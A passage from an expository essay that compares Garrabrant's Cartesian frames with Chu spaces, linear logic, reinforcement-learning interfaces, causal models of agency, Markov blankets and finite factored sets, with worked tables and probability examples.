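They propose using this to study the independence thesis about individual and group rationality. They contrast their proposal with work by Conor Mayo-Wilson, Kevin Zollman and David Danks, who asked whether learning strategies that succeed in isolation also succeed in groups. In that work, a group is rational if all its members succeed, and the group has no actions of its own. With frames, the group has its own options, so a modeller can judge its choice directly.

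A prisoner's dilemma shows how this might work. Let the worlds record both players' payoffs, with Alice's first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Alice defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get 1 each. As a single agent, the team has a frame with one column and four rows, one row for each world. It could have picked "2, 2", which both members prefer to "1, 1". Although each member chose well, the team chose badly by any standard that respects unanimous preferences.

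The example is easy because the members agree about those two worlds. They disagree about "2, 2" and "3, 0", so judging the team's choice between these requires a team preference. Combining frames shows what a group can do but doesn't determine what it should prefer. If the team's preference has to come from the members' rankings, Arrow's theorem applies again.

### Chu spaces

The definition of a Cartesian frame comes from pure mathematics. Abramsky (2009) traces it in *Big Toy Models* to an appendix that Po-Hsiang Chu wrote for a 1979 monograph by Michael Barr. Yves Lafont and Thomas Streicher independently introduced the version for ordinary sets in 1991 and called the objects "games", so the comparison with games is nearly 30 years older than Garrabrant's posts. Vaughan Pratt and his collaborators then studied the same objects under the name Chu spaces.

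The two vocabularies match term by term:

| Cartesian frames | Chu spaces |
|---|---|
| set of worlds, W | set of values, K |
| agent options | points |
| environment options | attributes |
| no duplicate rows | separated |
| no duplicate columns | extensional |

Morphisms are defined the same way for Cartesian frames and Chu spaces, and Abramsky already uses the name "biextensional collapse". He also proves that, for spaces with no duplicate columns, merging duplicate rows has the universal property that Rischel asked about in his comment on Garrabrant's work.

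Ordinary sets are an example of why one half of a morphism runs backwards. A set can be written as a table with a row for each member, a column for each subset, and a 1 wherever the member belongs to the subset. A function f from a set X to a set Y sends each member of X to a member of Y. It also sends each subset S of Y back to a subset of X, which contains every member that f maps into S. A member x belongs to this subset exactly when f(x) belongs to S, which is the morphism condition.

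*Chu Spaces* (Pratt, 1999) represents many other kinds of mathematical object as tables, including vector spaces and topological spaces (sets with a notion of nearness). Pratt also applied Chu spaces to Descartes' problem of how mind and body interact, so Garrabrant wasn't the first to connect them with Descartes.

Abramsky uses them for physics. His rows are the states of a physical system, his columns are yes/no questions about it, and each cell is the probability of a "yes". For the spin of an electron, part of the table is:

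| | Is it up? | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| **up** | 1 | ½ |
| **down** | 0 | ½ |
| **right** | ½ | 1 |

Quantum mechanics represents a state by a vector, and multiplying the vector by a non-zero number doesn't change any of the probabilities. Vectors that differ only by such a factor therefore have identical rows in the table, and merging those rows gives the physicists' usual definition of a state. Abramsky proves that the morphisms between such tables correspond exactly to the physically meaningful symmetries of quantum systems. Nothing in the table is an agent, so the algebra Garrabrant uses is not specific to agency.

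Abramsky's cells also suggest a way to include chance in a frame. Each cell must contain one member of W, but W can be any set, including a set of probability distributions. "Ensuring S" would then mean guaranteeing that the distribution belongs to S, so a frame could express claims such as "the agent can guarantee at least a 90% chance of staying dry".

Vannucci turns game forms into Chu spaces in a different way. For strategic game forms, his rows are complete combinations of the players' strategies, and his columns are outcomes. With B for Bach and S for Stravinsky, the concert example becomes:

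| | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B, B** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **B, S** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **S, B** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **S, S** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two middle rows are duplicates, although the concert frame has no duplicate rows. Merging them loses the information about who went where, so results about equivalent frames don't carry over to Vannucci's tables. His method has the advantage of covering any number of players, and he gives similar constructions for effectivity functions and game trees.

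### Linear logic

Garrabrant's symbols come from linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. In ordinary logic, a proof can use a premise any number of times, but linear logic treats premises more like resources, so "one coin buys a coffee" doesn't imply that the same coin buys two.

Counting resources splits the word "and" into separate operations. Imagine a café as the agent and its customer as the environment:

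| Linear logic | In the café | In frames |
|---|---|---|
| coffee & tea | the customer picks one, and the café must be ready for either | the environment picks the game |
| coffee ⊕ tea | the café picks one | the agent picks the game |
| coffee ⊗ tea | the café serves both | both agents act as a team |

Linear logic can treat A as a resource, such as a coffee, so "A and A" differs from A, though the two mean the same in ordinary logic. Similarly, the tensor of a frame with itself is usually a different frame, as with player 1's frame in the two-number game.

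Chu spaces are a model of linear logic, so its formulas can be interpreted as Cartesian frames. If linear logic proves that B follows from A, there is a morphism from A's frame to B's. Mathematicians can therefore use existing proofs in linear logic to find morphisms between frames. Garrabrant and colleagues call the connection deep but leave its uses for later work.

### Choosing a tool

Garrabrant's main additions to this mathematics are his definition of observability, his theory of subagents and his construction for time. Observability has a close precedent in economists' work on information sets without a game tree. The most distinctive result is that every subagent decomposes into a commitment and a team membership, which is useful mainly for redrawing the boundary of an agent.

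A game tree is usually more useful than a Cartesian frame to someone who already knows the players and the order of their moves. Coalition logic suits questions about which groups can force which outcomes. It has a complete set of proof rules, and researchers know how hard its formulas are to check. Choosing the best option requires probabilities and values, which Savage's and Jeffrey's decision theories provide.

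## Comparison with other models of agents

A Cartesian frame represents an agent and its environment as a table, whereas AI researchers mostly use models that start from a channel between the two, a list of variables, or a physical surface. Each of these models assumes something that a Cartesian frame leaves open, and most can express something a frame can't.

### Reinforcement learning as a frame

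Reinforcement learning starts from an interface, which is a fixed set of actions and a fixed set of observations. A Cartesian frame can encode any finite number of steps of interaction through this interface as a matrix. The rows are the agent's deterministic policies, the columns are the deterministic environments, and each cell holds the history produced by that policy in that environment.

Suppose there are two actions and two observations, the agent moves first, and the interaction lasts two cycles. The resulting frame has 16 histories and, after merging duplicate rows and columns, 8 rows and 64 columns. It is the transpose of the earlier two-round frame, in which the environment moved first.

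In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) note the same symmetry in the interface between agent and environment, where swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. Their agents and environments can also behave randomly, which a frame can represent by using probability distributions over histories as its worlds.

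Reinforcement learning assumes that the agent observes its observations. By Garrabrant's test, the agent in the 8-by-64 frame observes nothing of interest. Any two histories with different first actions share a column, because some environment would produce both. An observable set must contain all the histories in a column or none of them, so if it contains a history that begins with 0, it contains every history that begins with 1, and vice versa. The only observable sets are therefore the empty set and the set of all 16 histories. As in the two-round game, the test doesn't capture that a later action can depend on an earlier observation.

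AIXI adds a total reward for each cell and a weight for each column to a Cartesian frame. The columns are AIXI's programs. Programs that give the same outputs throughout the agent's life are duplicate columns, so merging them adds their weights.

A frame has neither rewards nor weights, but it can describe events that AIXI's model excludes. As Wyeth and Hutter point out, nothing that happens in AIXI's environment can overwrite its policy. In a frame, an environment that overwrites the agent's program is a column in which the original policy eventually stops making a difference. The worlds then have to include facts beyond actions and observations, such as which program the machine is running.

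The agent in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* has beliefs about whole universes, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its perceptions. It predicts the consequences of an action by conditioning on taking it, so its choice can be evidence about the environment, for instance when another agent runs the same program. A Cartesian frame can't represent this kind of evidence because it has no probabilities.

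Recent work on what capable agents must contain also keeps the interface between agent and environment fixed. Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that agents competent at a rich enough family of tasks must have a world model. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) extends this result to agents that see only part of their environment.

### Measuring influence in bits

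Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions influence its observations. Plasticity measures the reverse, how much its observations influence its actions. Both rely on mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. To count influence in one direction only, Abel and colleagues build on directed information:

$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};\, O_i \mid O_{1:i-1})$$

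Each term is the information that the actions so far give about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations gave. One standard definition of empowerment is the largest value of this sum that any available policy can achieve.

The two directions add up to the total mutual information between actions and observations:

$$I(A_{1:n}; O_{1:n}) = I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) + I(O_{1:n} \hookrightarrow A_{1:n})$$

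The hooked arrow indicates that an observation can influence only later actions. In the two-cycle example, two binary actions contain at most 2 bits, so the total flow in both directions is at most that. If the agent tosses a coin for each action and the environment copies every action, 2 bits flow from actions to observations and none flow back. If instead the agent and the environment each toss a coin in the first cycle and copy the other's result in the second, one bit flows each way.

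Abel and colleagues extend this conservation law to arbitrary stretches of time and use it to prove that an agent's plasticity and empowerment can be in tension. This result resembles Garrabrant's theorem that no set is both controllable and observable in a frame with at least one column, but it concerns total amounts of influence rather than single facts. An agent can gain controllables and observables together, as the blind agent would by looking out of the window.

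A bystander with a single option observes everything by Garrabrant's definition, but it has no plasticity, because nothing it observes can change what it does. Plasticity is closer to what people ordinarily mean by responding to something.

Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. Every Cartesian frame has a dual that swaps the agent and environment, but what one side controls need not be what the other observes. In the dual of the blind umbrella frame, the weather is the agent and controls whether it rains, but the blind agent in the original frame doesn't observe whether it rains.

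The paper speculates that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. Cartesian frames provide no such test. But a modeller has to specify an interface before measuring either property, so the test doesn't help decide where to draw the boundary between agent and environment.

### Causal models and the choice of variables

Judea Pearl's causal models start from variables. Each variable is a node in a diagram, and an arrow from one node to another represents a direct influence. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses these models to identify which parts of the world are agents. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way, and uses this definition to derive an algorithm for finding agents in data.

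By this definition, Shah's atmosphere isn't an agent, because it would keep trapping sunlight even if doing so froze the ice sheets. A person, by contrast, would start leaving their umbrella at home if they discovered that umbrellas attract lightning. Expressing this difference would take two tables with the same rows but different worlds in the cells, plus a record of which row the agent picks in each table, but frames have no way to record the agent's choice.

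According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), the algorithm needs an ordinary causal diagram plus extra "mechanism variables", which set how the ordinary variables behave, and it assumes that some variables represent agents' utilities. In one example, the algorithm finds an agent when the model includes mechanism variables but not when it omits them, although the two versions are essentially the same causal model. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* avoids this by using ordinary causal models, and it treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree.

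Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the choice of variables, which they call a "frame". Abel and colleagues, who don't cite Garrabrant, use this in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* to argue that whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on a frame of reference.

Garrabrant's main complaint about Pearl's models is that they handle multiple levels of detail poorly. In his interview on AXRP, he considers an agent that another agent simulates. If the diagram has one node for the agent and another for the simulation, which is a less detailed copy, then the copy is a deterministic function of the original. Pearl's methods for inferring causes from data work poorly when some variables determine others. It is also unclear which node should have an arrow to the agent's effects.

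This reflects a philosophical disagreement about variables. Garrabrant holds that a variable is nothing more than the information it carries, a view he calls "variable non-realism". On this view, if X and X′ always have the same value, there is no fact about which of them influences Y. In a Cartesian frame, a less detailed description of an agent is a relabelling of the worlds, so there is no second node to connect.

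Pearl's diagrams have an advantage in representing tampering. If X is a thermometer reading and X′ is its display in another room, someone could tamper with the display and leave the thermometer alone. A causal model can represent this by cutting the arrow into X′, without adding worlds. A frame needs worlds in which the reading and the display differ, and an option that produces them.

### Boundaries in space

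Abel and colleagues suggest that the boundary of an agent could be a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Given the state b of the blanket, the inside i and the outside o are independent:

$$P(i, o \mid b) = P(i \mid b)\, P(o \mid b)$$

For a living cell, the Markov blanket might be the membrane. Once we know the state of the membrane, we can learn nothing more about the liquid around the cell by studying its inside. Calling the membrane a Markov blanket is a claim about probabilities, so someone with enough data could find it false.

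Markov blankets and the boundaries in Andrew Critch's work can both be used to specify where an agent is. A Cartesian frame doesn't give a location, because an option such as "take the umbrella" has no position in space. However, Markov blankets don't represent choice. A stone may have a valid blanket at its surface, but the equation that defines the blanket doesn't indicate whether anything inside the stone could have been otherwise. Frames can also describe agents without a surface, such as an algorithm running on computers in several countries.

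Garrabrant's thick frames have nearly the same structure as the equation for a Markov blanket. A thick frame specifies which combinations of inside and outside are possible, and a Markov blanket also gives their probabilities.

### Features and probabilities

Stuart Armstrong's generalised models add features and probabilities to a set of worlds. A feature is a question with a list of possible answers, such as "what is the weather?" A frame fits this pattern if we take the agent's option, the environment's option and the resulting world as its features. For the blind umbrella frame, these features have 2, 2 and 4 possible values, which makes 16 combinations. Only the four combinations that match the frame's cells are possible, and a modeller can give each a probability.

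The probabilities can link the agent's choice to the environment. Suppose a Newcomb predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent is equally likely to take one box or both:

| | full | empty |
|---|---|---|
| **take one** | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| **take both** | 0.005 | 0.495 |

The opaque box is full with probability 0.99 if she takes one box and 0.01 if she takes both. If the predictor is perfect, she never takes one box and finds it empty, or takes both and finds the opaque one full, so the modeller can rule out those combinations. A frame with these rows and columns can't exclude them, because it must assign a world to every pair of row and column. So this translation turns any finite frame into a model with features, but some models with features don't translate back into frames with the same options.

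The probabilities still don't determine how many boxes to take, because they would be the same if the choice and the boxes' contents merely had a common cause.

### A dimension for each agent

A frame has one agent, and Garrabrant handles groups by combining frames. Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, instead adds dimensions to the table. His "Cartesian object" has a set of options for each agent and a function that assigns a world to every combination:

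$$C = (A^1, \dots, A^n, \cdot)$$

A table with one dimension per agent represents Jack, Kate and Luke's vote about the party as a cube with 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. Because the cube lists everyone involved, it avoids the spurious columns that appear when a modeller uses the tensor on frames that leave out too much. For example, if Alice and Bob are the only people in a two-dimensional table, the button never goes down by itself. But the modeller has to know all the agents in advance, as in game theory.

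Marks defines what one agent can ensure by combining that agent's option with an environment option, but a cell of the cube requires an option from every agent. The definition works if "environment" means everyone else's choices together.

He also defines a weaker form of ensuring called manageability, which requires only that an option produce the desired result with probability at least θ, given how the other agents behave. This would help with almost perfect Newcomb predictors. If the predictor is right with probability 0.99 and otherwise fills the box whatever the agent chooses, she can't prevent a full box in Garrabrant's sense, but with θ = 0.95 she can manage either a full box or an empty one.

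Marks uses this framework to model language models as simulators, systems that internally represent many possible processes. The simulated processes are the agents in his tables. He keeps Garrabrant's notation, which was designed to study the boundary between agent and environment, but drops that distinction, which he considers unimportant in this application.

### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant's later theory of finite factored sets also starts from a set of worlds, but it breaks the set down into variables. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) defines a factorization of a set as a collection of partitions, called factors, that meets two conditions. No factor has just one piece, and any choice of one piece from each factor leaves exactly one element that belongs to all the chosen pieces. A finite factored set is a finite set together with a factorization.

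The four umbrella worlds have three partitions into pairs:

- Weather: {ur, nr} and {us, ns}
- Umbrella: {ur, us} and {nr, ns}
- Match, or whether the umbrella matches the rain: {ur, ns} and {nr, us}

Any two of these partitions form a factorization. For example, ur is the only world where "it rains" and "the umbrella matches the rain" are both true. The only other factorization has a single factor, which puts each world in its own piece.

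The history of a partition X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors that determines which piece of X a world belongs to. Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. X comes before Y if h(X) is contained in h(Y), and strictly before Y if h(Y) also contains something else. The choice of factors therefore fixes the order:

| Factors | h(weather) | h(umbrella) | h(match) | What comes last |
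|---|---|---|---|---|
| weather, umbrella | weather | umbrella | both | match |
| weather, match | weather | both | match | umbrella |
| umbrella, match | both | umbrella | match | weather |

In the first row, a person chooses whether to take an umbrella without seeing the weather. In the second, the person decides whether to match the umbrella to the rain, so this decision and the weather together determine whether they take it. In the third, the weather depends on whether the person takes the umbrella.

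Probabilities can help to choose between them. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a forgetful person who looks out of the window gets the umbrella right 90% of the time, in rain and sun alike:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **umbrella** | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| **no umbrella** | 0.03 | 0.63 |

The weather and the match are independent, since the probability of rain with an umbrella is 0.27, which equals 0.3 × 0.9. No other pair of the three partitions is independent. Garrabrant proves that two partitions are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. So unless the numbers are a coincidence, the weather and the match are orthogonal.

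That is enough to show that the weather comes strictly before the umbrella. If we know the umbrella and the match, we know the weather, so

$$h(\text{weather}) \subseteq h(\text{umbrella}) \cup h(\text{match})$$

The weather and the match have no factor in common, so every factor in h(weather) is in h(umbrella). By the same argument, every factor in h(match) is in h(umbrella). The match isn't certain, so its history contains at least one factor, and this factor is in h(umbrella) but not in h(weather).

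Garrabrant's proof allows a larger factored set with details that the four worlds leave out, as long as a function maps each of its elements to one of those worlds. The conclusion holds for every such model that has the same orthogonality facts.

A coincidence in the probabilities can break this inference. If it rained on exactly half of all days, the umbrella would also be independent of the match, and the same argument would put the umbrella strictly before the weather. No factored set fits both conclusions. On AXRP, Garrabrant admits that neither his theory nor Pearl's deals well with probabilities like ½, which he treats as special coincidences. The inference also relies on the person being equally forgetful in rain and sun, because otherwise the weather and the match wouldn't be independent.

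### Frames as factored sets with two factors

Every finite frame with at least two rows and two columns gives a factored set. Its elements are the pairs in A × E, its factors are the row and the column, and the evaluation function sends each pair to a world. Garrabrant writes that a model with two factors "is in effect a Cartesian frame", except that it doesn't specify which factor is the agent.

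The frame with the window has 4 × 2 = 8 row-column pairs for its four worlds. The column alone determines the weather, while the umbrella depends on both the row and the column. The weather therefore comes before the umbrella, and the modeller doesn't have to specify a sequence of moments. In the blind frame, the row alone determines the umbrella, so neither the weather nor the umbrella comes before the other.

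The hidden elements matter when a meteor is possible. That story has five worlds, and a set with a prime number of elements can't be split into more than one factor. The pairs of rows and columns don't have this problem because there are 4 × 3 = 12 of them, and 12 is not prime.

Two factors can't express much order, though. When Yosef and Zoe write a three-digit number, Yosef's row determines the first digit, but the second and third digits each depend on both his row and Zoe's column. The second and third digits therefore have the same history, so neither comes strictly before the other.

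A third factor solves this. Yosef's eight rows combine two choices of first digit with four rules for the third, so we can treat the choice and the rule as separate factors. Zoe's column is the other factor. The first digit depends only on Yosef's choice, the second also depends on Zoe's column, and the third depends on all three factors, which puts the digits in the right order. Garrabrant mentions the general version of this construction, in which one member of a team is one factor and the whole team is a pair of factors.

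Splitting Yosef's row in this way still relies on knowing how he chooses. But the paper's other worked example shows that probabilities can reveal the order of three digits. Suppose Yosef's first digit is 1 with probability 0.7, Zoe copies it with probability 0.9, and Yosef then copies her digit with probability 0.8. These probabilities produce the pattern that Garrabrant uses:

- The first digit is independent of whether the first two digits match.
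- Given the second digit, the third is independent of the first, and of whether the first two match.
- Without that information, the third digit is related to both.
- The second digit doesn't completely determine the third.

Garrabrant proves from the corresponding orthogonality facts that the first digit comes strictly before the second and the second strictly before the third. This is much closer to his original aim than the time construction for frames, where the modeller supplied the time steps, but it needs a probability distribution, which frames don't have. He doesn't know whether an algorithm could always determine if a proposed order follows from a given collection of orthogonality facts.

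Garrabrant concludes that factored sets capture a meaningful notion of time and that Cartesian frames "mostly" fail to. The Yosef example supports this, because a frame's two factors can't separate the second digit from the third.

### Observation and subagents without frames

Factored sets also have a version of observation. An agent observes an event S if its choice is orthogonal to whether S happens and, when S doesn't happen, to everything the agent cares about. It can then safely act as though S were true. These conditions resemble the frame for the rainy-day teammate, who can't affect the weather and has no influence on sunny days.

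Two puzzles from decision theory each violate one of the conditions. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes, but her choice is related to what the predictor put there, so she doesn't "observe" the contents. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands tails. If it lands heads, he pays her only if he predicts she would have paid after tails. Her choice can't affect the coin, but it affects what happens after heads, so she doesn't "observe" that the coin landed tails.

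Subagents carry over less neatly. On AXRP, Garrabrant describes a large team that deals with the world only through official channels. An outsider who knows the team's official output learns nothing more about the world by finding out what one member chose. He therefore calls C a subagent of D if C is orthogonal to the world given D. This condition is symmetric between C and the world, so it also makes the world a subagent of D, which is strange. Garrabrant suggests that the translation from frames may lose something here.

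Cartesian frames also have the advantage that they can be infinite. Many results about factored sets require a finite set. In an infinite one, a variable may not even have a history, which is defined as the smallest set of factors that determines it. For example, any infinite tail of an infinite sequence of coin tosses determines whether there are only finitely many heads. But no toss belongs to every such tail, so there is no smallest set of tosses that determines this.

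Garrabrant hoped to bring much of the theory of Cartesian frames into his newer framework, factored sets. He told AXRP that he had become more confused about how to define an agent, because his definition of agency as time travel makes less sense once time is explained using factored sets. He vaguely hoped to save the definition by looking for agents where different notions of time conflict.
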